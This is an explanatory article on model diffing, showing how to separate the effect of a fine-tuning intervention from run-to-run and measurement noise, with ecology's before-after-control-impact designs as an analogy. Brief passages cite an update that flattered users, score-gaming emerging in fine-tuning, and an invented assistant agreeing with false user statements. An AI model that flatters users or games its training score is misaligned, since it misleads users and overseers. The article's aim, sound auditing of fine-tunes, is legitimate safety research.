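# Separating the effects of fine-tuning from training noise when comparing model versions

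## What a comparison of two model versions measures

Developers usually make a new version of a large language model by fine-tuning an existing one, called the base model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose such as answering questions politely or calling software tools. To find out what a fine-tune did, researchers usually compare the new model with its base and look for differences, either in what the two models write or in the numbers inside them. They find many, but it is hard to tell where a difference came from, because some would have appeared after any fine-tuning, some depend on chance during training, and some come from the measurement tool.

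### Fine-tuning and its random choices

A language model consists of layers of numerical weights, and training nudges those weights step by step until the output comes closer to a target. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter. The AI company Thinking Machines (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, gives the method as

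W′ = W + γBA

where W is one of the original weight matrices, γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W. In the company's experiments LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, and fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Training starts with B at zero and A full of random numbers. The adapted model is therefore identical to its base before the first step, yet two runs of the same fine-tune can set out with different values in A.

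What fine-tuning trains a model to do depends on the method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate model to score them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that modern post-training runs several stages of this sort in sequence. A comparison between a base model and a finished chat model therefore measures their combined effect.

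A recipe is everything that specifies a training run except the random choices: the data, the objective, the number of steps, and the hyperparameters (settings such as step size). A run is one execution of a recipe and produces one model. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the adapter matrix A and the order of the training examples. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) treats a recipe as a function that takes a base model and a seed and returns a fine-tuned model. A rerun changes only the seed and returns a different model. The size of the difference depends partly on which choices the seed controls. The paper's LoRA runs varied in both the adapter's starting values and the data order. Its GRPO runs used full fine-tuning and all started from the same weights.

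### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Comparing two models' behaviour is simple in principle, since both can answer the same prompts. Comparing their internals starts from activations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the activation vector h, for each token (a word or part of a word). Single entries in this vector seldom correspond to anything a person could name.

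A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this as

h ≈ Dz, with few non-zero entries in z

Each column of D is a learned direction called a latent, and the matching entry of z gives its strength on the current token. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the size of z that drives most of its entries to zero. Chen and colleagues use a dictionary of 32,768 latents, of which only 50 can be active at once. A researcher then reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a meaning for it, such as "the user is asking for something harmful". That label is a hypothesis about a feature of the model. The dictionary is also the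 product of a training run with its own random choices.

### Model diffing

A programmer reviewing a new version of some software reads only the diff, the list of lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) credits OpenAI's Clarity team with first proposing, in 2018, that reviewers could check a model's safety in the same way, by looking at how it has changed since a version already in use. Evan Hubinger described the idea publicly in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, as a systematic comparison of models at the level of concepts, which could also let an overseer follow a model as it evolves during training. The term "model diffing" has since acquired a narrower sense, recorded in a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, of studying what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Older methods for comparing networks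 mostly scored how similar two whole representations were, whereas a model diff has to identify what changed.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) open by asking whether model diffing could have caught an OpenAI update that flattered users to an absurd degree before it was released. They give two reasons for optimism. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as flattery or gaming the training score, also emerge during fine-tuning. They concede that base models can probably show these behaviours too, but expect fine-tuning to change how often the behaviours occur and what triggers them.

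Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with its base model. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that learns one set of latents for both models, with a separate direction for each model. A latent counts as specific to one model if its direction is strong in that model and almost absent in the other. Out of a million latents, between four and five thousand were specific to each model. Some of these had a clear meaning, but most did not. Dumas and colleagues later found that this kind of crosscoder can make latents appear specific to one model when they are not.

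Simply subtracting one model's activations from another's can also reveal information about training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers subtracted a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and averaged the difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. When they added this average difference back into the fine-tuned model as it wrote, its answers resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to the results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of a fine-tune as agents that could only chat with the models. But the researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to data that all share one theme, and mixing unrelated text into the training set mostly removed them. A strong trace may therefore result as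 much from the narrowness of the dataset as from what the model learned from it.

Nearly all of this work compares one base model with one fine-tuned run. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers who do this assume a second run of the same recipe would have landed close to the first. In their own test, the distance between two SFT reruns was more than half the distance from either rerun to the base. They note that studies usually lack both the same statistic for the base model, which some studies of a single fine-tuned model omit, and the spread among runs of one recipe.

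### Four parts of one difference

Crediting a change to one ingredient of the training, called the intervention, means claiming that the model would have turned out differently if the developer had run the same training without it. The intervention might be a batch of documents, a term in the reward, or a whole training stage. Comparing against the base model cannot test this claim, because the base model lacks the rest of the fine-tuning as well as the intervention. A better comparison is a control run, which matches the treated run except that the intervention is absent or replaced by something neutral. Barez and colleagues describe a general version, the forked-run experiment, in which researchers start several training runs from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model), vary a single factor, and compare the results. Ecologists reason in much the same way when they use before-after-control-impact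 designs to study whether a power plant changed a river.

Suppose the quantity of interest is a single number, such as the rate of some behaviour. Let b be its true value in the base model. Let C be its average over all possible seeds of the control recipe, T the same average for the treated recipe, and t the true value in the one treated run at hand. Each reading also contains an error from the measuring tool, e₁ for the treated run and e₀ for the base. Then

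observed difference = (T − C) + (C − b) + (t − T) + (e₁ − e₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is exact for any values. Its four terms are the effect of the intervention, the effect of fine-tuning of any kind, run-to-run noise, and instrument noise. Comparing one base model with one fine-tuned run measures only the total.

| Part of the difference | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
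| Intervention (T − C) | The average of several treated runs against the average of several control runs |
| Fine-tuning of any kind (C − b) | The average of several control runs against the base model |
| Run-to-run noise (t − T) | One treated run against reruns of the same recipe, with instrument noise kept small |
| Instrument noise (e₁ − e₀) | Repeated readings of one unchanged model, or a test with a known answer |

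An invented example shows how far the total can mislead. An editor rewrites the replies in a set of customer-service dialogues in a warmer tone, which is the intervention, and a company fine-tunes an assistant on the edited dialogues. The base model agrees with 10 of 100 false statements by users and the fine-tuned model agrees with 24, so the warm tone appears to have added 14.

The company then scores the fine-tuned model many more times, and its average settles at 23. Three reruns of the recipe, scored just as thoroughly, come out at 18, 20 and 19, so the average across all four treated runs is 20. Four control runs on the original, unedited dialogues come out at 15, 17, 14 and 18, an average of 16. The base model stays at 10. Of the 14 extra agreements, the warm tone accounts for 4 and fine-tuning on customer-service dialogues for 6. The other 4 are noise, because the first run came out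 3 above its recipe's average and the first scoring was 1 too high. The warm tone's effect of 4 is itself only an estimate from eight runs, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 7.5.

Real cases are less clear-cut, partly because the boundary between the first two parts depends on which control the researcher picks. If the company had deleted the warm replies instead of restoring the originals, the control runs would have used less data, and the "intervention" would have included the effect of extra training.

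Run-to-run noise also need not average out to zero in models that companies release. Lambert advises teams to train the best few settings with several seeds to find the strongest model, and notes that a team can benefit from a lucky outlier. An outsider who compares such a model with its base is studying a run the team chose for its high score, so t − T is probably biased upward on whatever the team was selecting for.

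Random instrument noise is the easiest part to reduce, because researchers can score the same model again. Repetition does not correct a tool that errs in the same direction each time, so researchers also need a test case with a known answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a toy model whose shared and model-specific factors are known in advance. The toy model reproduced a pattern that a crosscoder had found between real models, but the pattern vanished with a larger dictionary and fewer factors. This suggests that such differences can come partly from training the dictionary.

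The simple sum also fails for distances. Many comparisons of model internals report how far apart two models are. A distance cannot be negative, so chance differences add up instead of canceling, and two runs of the same training recipe are always some distance apart. A fine-tuned model's distance from its base model means little without a measurement of the distance between such reruns.

### Three claims that need different evidence

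The weakest claim a comparison can support is that *this model differs from its base*. The claim covers only these two models, and it needs only a measurement good enough to rule out instrument noise. It holds comfortably in the invented example, at 23 against 10. This is enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether to release this particular model, where the reviewer doesn't need to know whether a rerun would have behaved better.

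The claim that *this recipe reliably produces the difference* is about a procedure, and researchers cannot establish it by examining one model, however carefully. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished claims about the procedure from claims about a single model for BERT, a language model that thousands of papers had studied, mostly through a handful of released copies. They trained 25 new copies with different random starting weights and data order. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the new copies, but it beat all 25 at spotting duplicate questions and did worse than them on a reading-comprehension test. Small changes in the training set-up may explain part of that. Even so, a paper on the original alone could have reported a result as a property of BERT when none of the 25 new copies shared it. Repeating the training runs addresses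 this problem. The invented company did this, and all four treated runs came out between 18 and 23, well above the base model's 10.

Those reruns can't show whether the customer-service dialogues cause the warm tone, because all four have the tone and all four include the dialogues. Showing that *this ingredient of the recipe causes the difference* requires control runs without it, preferably several, since chance affects the result of any single run. Sellam and colleagues recommend pairing models where possible, so that each model with the intervention has a counterpart without it that started from the same pretrained copy. Subtracting the results within each pair then removes part of the chance variation. *ModelDiff* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) takes another approach. It compares learning algorithms, defined as maps from training datasets to models, using statistical predictors of how a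 model's output would change if particular training examples were missing.

An ingredient of a training recipe can cause bad behaviour without producing it reliably. If it raises the share of runs that turn out badly from one in ten to four in ten, it is an important cause, even though most runs of the recipe never show the behaviour. This average effect does not establish whether the ingredient caused the behaviour in any single model. A control run with the same seed comes closest to establishing that, but once the training data differ, the two runs can diverge for reasons that have little to do with the content of the data.

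## The before-after-control-impact design in ecology

An ecologist who wants to know how a power plant changed a river has a harder version of this problem, because nobody can rerun the same ten years without the plant. There is usually one plant on one stretch of water, and the regulator wants to know about that place. Rainfall, fishing and warm summers change the river at the same time. The before-after-control-impact (BACI) design addresses this by also monitoring a control site that the plant does not affect. Ecologists have disagreed for decades about how much this comparison can prove.

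### From two simple comparisons to one contrast

Schwarz (2025), in *Design and Analysis of BACI Studies*, uses the example of a reservoir that receives the discharge from a new industrial plant. The fish there had an average mass of 2.0 kg before construction and 2.1 kg afterwards. In a before-after comparison, the estimated effect of the plant is the 0.1 kg increase, but that figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods, which might include a run of wet years or more accurate measuring devices.

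A control-impact comparison uses only the later measurements and compares the reservoir with a similar lake that has no plant. Fish in that lake averaged 2.0 kg in the later period, so the reservoir's fish were again 0.1 kg heavier. This comparison attributes every difference between the two lakes to the plant, including differences that existed before the plant.

The control lake's earlier figure reverses the conclusion. Its fish averaged 1.8 kg at the start, so they gained 0.2 kg while the reservoir's fish gained only 0.1 kg. The BACI contrast is the difference between those two changes:

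BACI contrast = (impact after − impact before) − (control after − control before)

In kilograms this gives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Schwarz recommends working with natural logarithms for most quantities, since a difference between two logarithms reflects a ratio and comes out the same in grams as in kilograms. On that scale the contrast is

(ln 2.1 − ln 2.0) − (ln 2.0 − ln 1.8) ≈ 0.049 − 0.105 = −0.056

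If the reservoir's fish had grown by the same proportion as the control lake's, they would have reached 2.22 kg. They were about 5.5 per cent lighter than that.

Algebra shows why both simple comparisons had the wrong sign. Let E be the plant's effect, s the change both lakes would have undergone without the plant, and g the initial gap between the lakes, all on the log scale.

| Comparison | Result for the reservoir | Quantity it estimates |
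|---|---|---|
| Before-after | +0.049 | E + s |
| Control-impact | +0.049 | E + g |
| BACI contrast | −0.056 | E |

In this example s and g both happen to be 0.105. Weighing more fish would not have corrected either simple comparison, because a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of E + s or E + g. The BACI contrast removes s because s is part of the change at both lakes, and removes g because g is present in both periods.

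### What the contrast assumes

The subtraction is valid only if the two sites would have changed by the same amount without the plant. The sites can differ in other ways; for example, fish in one lake can be heavier throughout. Nobody can observe how the reservoir would have changed without the plant, so ecologists look for signs that the sites were already changing differently before it opened. Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, did this with animals living near the San Onofre nuclear power station in California. For one marine worm, the difference between the impact site and the control site was already falling over the 30 months before start-up. A BACI contrast would have included the rest of that decline in the station's estimated effect. Correcting for it would require guessing how the trend would have continued, and Stewart-Oaten and colleagues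 thought it safer to leave such a species out of the analysis.

Whether two sites move in parallel also depends on the scale. Suppose the fish stock of an impact lake grows from 10 to 13 tonnes while that of a control lake grows from 2 to 3. The impact lake gained 2 tonnes more than the control, but it grew by only 30 per cent while the control grew by 50 per cent, so the contrast on the log scale is negative. Good and bad seasons tend to multiply populations by some factor, which favours logarithms, but Stewart-Oaten and colleagues recommend testing the choice on the early data. In nine years of counts of a small arthropod near San Onofre, the raw difference between the sites depended strongly on how abundant the animal was (P < 0.0001). After they took logarithms, they no longer found a significant dependence (P = 0.16).

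The control site must also be outside the plant's influence. If warm cooling water also reaches the control beach, the subtraction removes part of the effect along with the background change. A very distant control avoids this but may have different weather. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues ask for a control far enough away to be largely beyond the discharge, but close enough to share the natural events that cause long-term changes in the population.

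Schwarz adds the assumption that the average is stable before the impact, shifts quickly when it occurs, and is then stable again. BACI designs therefore suit large, permanent changes and are poor at detecting small or gradual ones, or changes in how much a population fluctuates. If damage builds up over ten years, the average for the period after the impact begins combines early years with almost no damage and late years with a great deal. For such cases, ecologists have other designs that follow a trend over time or a gradient of distance from the source.

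### Pseudoreplication

The contrast is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on what counts as an independent observation. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gives the example of an ecologist testing whether maple leaves rot faster in one metre of water than in ten. The ecologist sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags may well show a clear difference, but that difference is between two spots, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. For a claim about depth, the ecologist has only one observation at each depth and no way to estimate how much spots at the same depth vary.

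Hurlbert defined pseudoreplication as testing for an effect with a measure of random error that doesn't suit the hypothesis. In experiments, it usually happens because researchers apply a treatment once and take many samples, or because they treat related measurements as independent. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found the error in 27 per cent of them, and in 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests.

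Schwarz analyses invertebrate counts from streams at a small hydroelectric project. Researchers sampled up to five quadrats (small sampling plots) per stream each year, for five years before the plant started and five years after. No stream served as a control, so the data cannot separate the plant's effect from other causes, but they do show that the relevant sample size is the number of years rather than the number of counts. One stream supplied 45 counts over ten years. Schwarz averaged the counts within each year, then compared the five yearly averages from before the plant started with the five from after. The estimated rise was about 20 per cent, or 0.185 on the log scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.364).

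Two kinds of random variation contribute to that margin. Counts varied between quadrats in the same year with a standard deviation of 0.140, and the stream as a whole varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.105. With k years in each period and n quadrats per year, the standard error of the before-after difference is

SE = √[(2/k)(0.105² + 0.140²/n)]

Five years and five quadrats give a standard error of 0.077. Ten times as many quadrats would reduce it only to 0.067, and an unlimited number to 0.066, because more quadrats do not reduce the year-to-year term. Doubling the number of years, still with five quadrats, would reduce it to 0.055. An analyst who treated all 45 counts as independent would get roughly 0.052 without collecting any more data, and would be much too confident in the result.

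More years of monitoring can reduce year-to-year noise, but they are slow and expensive, and a control site can reduce it too. Measurements from the two streams in the study rose and fell so closely together that Schwarz's model estimated the yearly variation specific to one stream at zero. If one stream had been beyond the plant's influence, subtracting its measurements from the other's each year would have removed nearly all of the year-to-year noise.

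### One control site, sampled many times

In 1979 the ecologist R. H. Green recommended a BACI design with one sampling occasion before the impact and one after, and many samples on each occasion. Hurlbert rejected this design because he thought a test on such data could show that two locations differed, but not that the discharge was responsible, since the true difference between any two locations changes all the time. He did not think repeated visits would solve the problem either, because successive samples from one place are related to each other. He advised ecologists in this position to publish graphs and tables of their data and leave out the significance test.

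Stewart-Oaten and colleagues agreed with him about Green's design but disagreed about nearly everything else. They distinguished systematic influences on a population, such as the seasons, the local currents and the presence of the plant, from random ones, such as storms, births and the movements of individual animals. If the same years could happen again with the same systematic influences, the population would follow a different path. The quantity to estimate is the average over all those possible paths, which corresponds to the average over seeds for a training recipe. An ecologist sees only one path. Many samples taken on one day show where the path is on that day, but not how far it strays from the average, and Green's test used the scatter among those samples as its measure of error.

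Their remedy was to sample the impact site and the control site at the same time, on many dates before and after start-up. However many samples the ecologist takes on a date, only one number from that date enters the analysis:

D = impact abundance − control abundance, usually in logarithms

A standard two-sample test then compares the average of D before start-up with its average afterwards. A storm that halves both populations has no effect on D. In a simple model that they give, the variance of D is

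Var(D) = σ² + 2A²(1 − r)

where σ² is the variance due to sampling error, A is the typical size of the natural fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the random shocks at the two sites. With r close to 1 the natural fluctuations almost disappear from the comparison. A good control site is therefore one that goes through the same accidents as the impact site, whether or not the two look alike.

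This also answers part of Hurlbert's point about related samples. The test requires successive differences to be independent, which they can be even when the samples are not. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues argue that only random events that are large, local and long-lasting will do serious harm. Sampling error swamps small events, brief ones fade before the next visit, and widespread ones affect both sites. If neighbouring differences still have a correlation of ρ, the test statistic t is too large by a factor of about √[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]. At ρ = 0.2 that is 22 per cent, so an apparent t of 3 should be about 2.4, a correction that would overturn a borderline result but not a strong one. In their own arthropod data, the differences still had significant serial correlation after the switch to logarithms (P = 0.03).

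They were less concerned that nobody had chosen the impact site at random. Random choice matters for a claim about what power plants do in general, but an impact assessment concerns one plant in one place. They could not rule out that some other large and lasting event had affected one of the two sites at about the time of start-up. They conceded that such an event would be very hard to detect from the data and that its probability would be hard to estimate objectively. They advised studying the mechanism by which the plant might act, and the mechanisms of any plausible rival explanation. For a power plant on the open ocean, they thought such an event was very unlikely to go unnoticed.

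### Several controls against one impact site

Underwood (1994), in *On beyond BACI*, rejected designs with a single control and called any conclusions from them "illogical". The objection is again about replication. Two undisturbed places can drift apart for local reasons, and a study with one control cannot measure how often or how far they do so. Underwood proposed asymmetrical designs, which compare the one impact site with several controls. To show an effect, the impact site must change by more than the controls differ among themselves.

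Schwarz illustrates the simplest version of the analysis with crab densities from a beach near a power plant's cooling-water outlet and from two control beaches in the same inlet, before and after the plant began operating.

| Beach | Mean log density before | Mean log density after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3.263 | 2.993 | −0.270 |
| Control 1 | 3.413 | 3.310 | −0.103 |
| Control 2 | 3.634 | 3.436 | −0.198 |

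Each beach contributes one number, its change. With m control beaches, the estimate and its standard error are

contrast = change at the impact site − average change at the controls

SE = s√(1 + 1/m)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes at the control beaches. For the crabs the contrast is −0.270 + 0.151 = −0.119, s is 0.067, and the standard error is 0.083. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.17 to 0.93. In plain terms, the plant may have cut the crab population by more than two thirds or more than doubled it.

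With the first control beach alone, the estimated contrast was −0.167, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.09. That interval was based on the scatter among quadrats within each beach and ignored how much whole beaches vary. Adding the second control beach made the interval four times as wide because the analysis now accounts for that variation, but has only two control beaches to estimate it from. The interval therefore has to extend 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

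Adding controls would narrow the interval considerably at first. If s stayed at 0.067, the interval would extend 0.20 on either side of the estimate with five controls and 0.16 with ten. But it would always extend at least about 0.13 each way, because there is only one impact beach and its natural variation does not average out. With one sampling period before and one after, a true effect the size of this estimate would be hard to tell from ordinary differences among beaches, however many controls the ecologist added.

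Underwood's designs can also detect an impact that changes how much a population fluctuates without changing its average abundance. They extend to sampling at several scales of space and time where populations at different sites rise and fall out of step, but Underwood found that the tests then generally had poor power.

Stewart-Oaten and the ecologist James Bence replied in 2001 that Underwood was treating an impact assessment as if it were a randomised experiment, according to *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs* (Smokorowski and Randall, 2017). In Stewart-Oaten and Bence's view, a BACI control is a covariate, a second series of measurements that the ecologist deliberately chooses because it tracks the impact site closely. Because the control is not drawn at random from a population of sites, they considered the variation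 among possible controls irrelevant and additional controls unnecessary.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the aim is to predict what the impact site would have done, one control with a correlation near 1 can do better than five that track the site poorly, and averaging in poor controls may make the prediction worse. But a prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to the plant, and the 1986 paper acknowledged that the chance of this was hard to estimate. Several controls let an ecologist measure that chance. Suppose the plant has no effect and every site is equally likely to show the largest fall. The impact site will then show it half the time with one control, a third of the time with two, as in the crab example, and one time in twenty with nineteen. A single control can support a stronger conclusion than this only with assumptions about how the differences between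 the sites behave over time. Those assumptions may be good ones, as Stewart-Oaten and colleagues argued for the open ocean, but the ecologist has to defend them from knowledge of the place. Hurlbert himself pointed out, twenty years after the original paper, that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments.

### Five designs in a simulation

Christie, Amano and colleagues (2019), in *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*, measured how much accuracy is lost with a poor design by using simulations, where the right answer is known. They created populations with an average density of 50 and imposed a step change. The size of the change at impact and control sites, and the initial gap between the two groups, came from 47 real ecological datasets. They then sampled the same kind of data using five designs: "after", which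 follows only the impact sites and only after the impact; before-after; control-impact, with sites not assigned at random; a randomised controlled trial; and BACI. They ran 1,000 scenarios with 125 combinations of sample sizes, and repeated each scenario 1,000 times.

The table below shows how the designs performed with six time steps in each period. Each percentage in the second column is either for all numbers of sites taken together or the lowest value across them. The percentages in the third column are the lowest values.

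| Design | Estimate in the right direction | Right direction and within 30 per cent of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| After | about 50% | 9.3% |
| Control-impact | about 75% | 20.4% |
| Before-after | about 76% | 22.4% |
| Randomised trial | at least 90.8% | 51.3% |
| BACI | at least 94.1% | 65.6% |

An "after" design identified the direction of the effect no more often than chance. The two intermediate designs, before-after and control-impact, got the direction right about three times in four, but their estimates were seldom close to the true size. Going from two control and two impact sites to fifty of each raised the BACI figure in the last column by 26.7 percentage points, but raised the before-after and control-impact figures by only 0.2 and 0.3. The confidence intervals for those two designs narrowed around the wrong value as the number of sites grew, so they contained the true effect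 less and less often.

BACI's drawback in small studies is that it estimates four averages, and the random error in all four goes into the result. With two impact and two control sites, about 45 per cent of the BACI intervals included zero, so those studies would have reported no significant effect. Only about 1 per cent would have reported a significant effect in the wrong direction. The 95 per cent intervals were also wider than they needed to be, since they contained the true effect about 99 per cent of the time.

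The size of BACI's advantage is partly due to how Christie and colleagues defined the true effect. They used the change at the impact sites minus the change at the control sites, which is the BACI contrast itself. This definition assumes that the sites would have changed in parallel without the impact, so the simulation cannot show how BACI performs when they would have diverged anyway. It also helps to explain why BACI, surprisingly, did better than a randomised trial. The true effect, as defined, excludes any initial difference between the two groups, but the simulated trial had no earlier measurements with which to subtract that difference. The evidence against the two intermediate designs is stronger, because the background changes and initial gaps that biased their estimates came from real data.

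Ecologists nevertheless rely heavily on the weaker designs. Christie and colleagues cite three literature surveys in which 48 to 89 per cent of studies used control-impact designs and 6 to 29 per cent used BACI designs. They also reanalysed 96 pooled results from three meta-analyses, giving more weight to studies with more accurate designs. About three quarters kept the same direction and statistical significance, while nineteen lost significance and three gained it.

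### Nine years on two rivers

Smokorowski and Randall studied a real impact rather than a simulated one. The Magpie River in Ontario has a hydroelectric dam, and until 2004 its operators had to limit the ramping rate, which is how fast they raised or lowered the flow. From 2005 there was no limit. The Batchawana River, which has no dam, served as the control. Researchers sampled fish and invertebrates in both rivers for three years before the change and six years after it. Annual flow in the two rivers tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.78.

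They analysed the record as if monitoring had covered only the first three years after the change, only the last three, or all six. The table gives the results of the test on differences between the rivers, corrected for the number of tests.

| Measure | First three years | Last three years | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertebrate diversity | Significant fall (p < 0.001) | No significant change (p = 0.75) | Significant fall (p = 0.01) |
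| Fish biomass, fast water | No significant change (p = 0.12) | Significant fall (p = 0.003) | No significant change (p = 0.01) |
| Fish biomass, slow water | No significant change (p = 0.49) | Significant fall (p = 0.003) | No significant change (p = 0.05) |

A regulator who stopped monitoring in 2007 would have concluded that the new regime harmed invertebrates and spared the fish, while one who saw only the last three years of data could have concluded nearly the opposite. Skipping years made the conclusions even less reliable. In a standard analysis of variance, the effect on invertebrate abundance was significant with data from 2005, 2007 and 2009, but not with data from 2006, 2008 and 2010.

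Some of this may reflect real biological change that was not a step change. Smokorowski and Randall point out that most of the fish they sampled live three to five years, so an effect on the population would take about that long to appear. The invertebrate result is weaker evidence because those data failed the test for parallel change on the chosen scale. A three-year drought also began in 2005, when the new regime started. It affected both rivers, but subtraction removes the drought's effect only if both rivers responded alike. An equal response is doubtful because the Magpie's dam had to release a minimum flow, while the Batchawana had no such protection.

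Simpler designs did no better on the same data. A before-after comparison on the Magpie alone found no significant change in either fish or invertebrates. A control-impact comparison of the later years found lower fish diversity in the Magpie than in the Batchawana. An ecologist with only that comparison might have blamed the dam's new regime, but the earlier data showed that the Magpie was already less diverse before the regime changed.

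There is also reason to doubt the p-values. Smokorowski and Randall took their test from Stewart-Oaten and colleagues, who allowed only one difference per sampling date, but they calculated a separate difference for each transect, or stretch of river, in each year. This gave them up to 24 differences before the change and up to 48 after it. Transects in one river share that river's good and bad years, just as quadrats in one stream do. With one difference per year, there would be only three differences before the change and either three or six after it. Fewer of the results would probably have been significant, and some of the disagreement between the early and late years may be ordinary yearly variation that the test did not count as error.

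## Choosing control runs for a fine-tune

A researcher who studies a fine-tune can design the control run, whereas the ecologists on the Magpie River had to use the Batchawana as it was for their control. The researcher can also repeat both the treated and the control run as often as the computing budget allows. This makes measurements from before the intervention largely unnecessary, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what the control run should contain.

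### From two rivers to two training runs

The parts of the ecologists' design correspond to parts of a training experiment.

| Ecology | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Impact site | A copy of the base model that goes through the treated recipe |
| Control site | A copy of the base model that goes through the control recipe |
| Before and after | The model at the start of the fine-tune and at its end |
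| Impact | The intervention, such as a batch of documents or a term in the reward |
| Changes at both sites, such as a run of wet years | The effect of fine-tuning of any kind |
| Local accidents, such as storms | The random choices in a run |
| Quadrats within one stream | Test questions put to one model |

Extra test questions, like extra quadrats, are therefore no substitute for more runs.

With b for the base model's value and C and T for the averages over control and treated runs, the BACI contrast is

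(T − b) − (C − b) = T − C

Two copies of one model have no initial gap, so a control-impact comparison, which gave E + g for the reservoir, gives the effect E alone. A before-after comparison still gives E + s, where s is now the effect of fine-tuning of any kind. The control-impact comparison is therefore sound for fine-tuning, although it did badly in the ecologists' simulation. Most studies instead make the before-after comparison, which also did badly there.

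Leaving out the base also removes some noise if the researcher would otherwise score it separately for each arm. T − C combines the errors of two averages instead of four, which halves the variance of the contrast if every average has the same error variance. If the researcher scores the base once and uses that score in both changes, its error cancels anyway.

Researchers should check that both runs started from the same weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small public model, with the main release of its base model. The cosine similarity between their weights was 0.00, while the other pairs of base and chat models in the study scored 0.99 or more. A different published checkpoint of the base model scored 0.995 and was probably the real starting point. The difference between the two unrelated models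 still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update on the measure under study, so that measure alone would not have revealed the mistake.

The biggest difference from ecology is that training can be randomised and repeated. An ecologist has to use knowledge of the place to argue that two sites would otherwise have changed in parallel. Copies of one base model differ only in the recipe and the seed, so under the same recipe they would change by the same amount on average. For the crabs, having only one impact beach limited precision, however many control beaches were added. Fine-tuning avoids that limit because the treated run can be repeated too.

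The result depends on where the two runs branch off. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which poor data early in training did permanent damage, while the same data later did not. An estimate of T − C therefore applies to an intervention at one point in a model's training, and a researcher interested in the last of several stages should branch just before it. Public releases seldom allow this. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares ten public base models with their chat versions and finds that the direction of the changes differs from pair to pair. The researchers ran their own experiments from a fixed base model, varying supervised fine-tuning and reward training separately, to trace such changes to a stage of training.

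### When the base model still matters

T − C measures the intervention's effect, but not whether the treated model is better or worse than the base model. Suppose a base model complies with 5 of 100 harmful requests, control runs with 20, and runs with some added safety examples with 12. The examples prevented 8 cases of compliance, but the treated model is still worse than the base model. T − C can also show an improvement when the control got worse and the treated model didn't change. Developers need the base model's score to tell these cases apart.

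The base also matters when researchers report a gain as a share of the remaining headroom, meaning the distance between the base model's score and the maximum. On a scale of 0 to 100,

(T − b)/(100 − b) − (C − b)/(100 − b) = (T − C)/(100 − b)

In the invented customer-service example, the base scored 10, so the warm tone's 4 points are 4.4 per cent of the headroom of 90. If the base had scored 80, the same 4 points would have been 20 per cent of the headroom. Logarithms avoid this dependence on the base score, which cancels as before because ln(T/b) − ln(C/b) = ln(T/C).

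For distances the subtraction fails altogether. Imagine that a control run moves a model 3 units east of its base and a treated run moves it 4 units north. The treated model is 1 unit farther from the base than the control, but the two fine-tuned models are 5 units apart. In general,

|dist(b, T) − dist(b, C)| ≤ dist(C, T) ≤ dist(b, T) + dist(b, C)

so two models at exactly the same distance from their base can be identical or can have moved in opposite directions. The remedy is to subtract before measuring length. For activations, (h_T − h_b) − (h_C − h_b) = h_T − h_C, and the length of that vector is the distance of interest, though it still contains run-to-run noise.

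Altaf did one training run on pairs of answers labelled with genuine preferences. In a second run, Altaf swapped half of the labels at random, which left nothing consistent to learn. The two weight updates had almost the same shape by every summary measure in the study, and only a comparison that accounted for direction distinguished them.

### What each control removes

"The same recipe without the intervention" can mean several things, and each control answers a different question.

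| Comparison run | What it shares with the treated run | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The whole recipe | Run-to-run noise |
| Same prompts, benign answers | Prompts, topic, format, amount of training | The answers, including their length and style |
| Generic data, same number of steps | Amount of training | Everything particular to the dataset |
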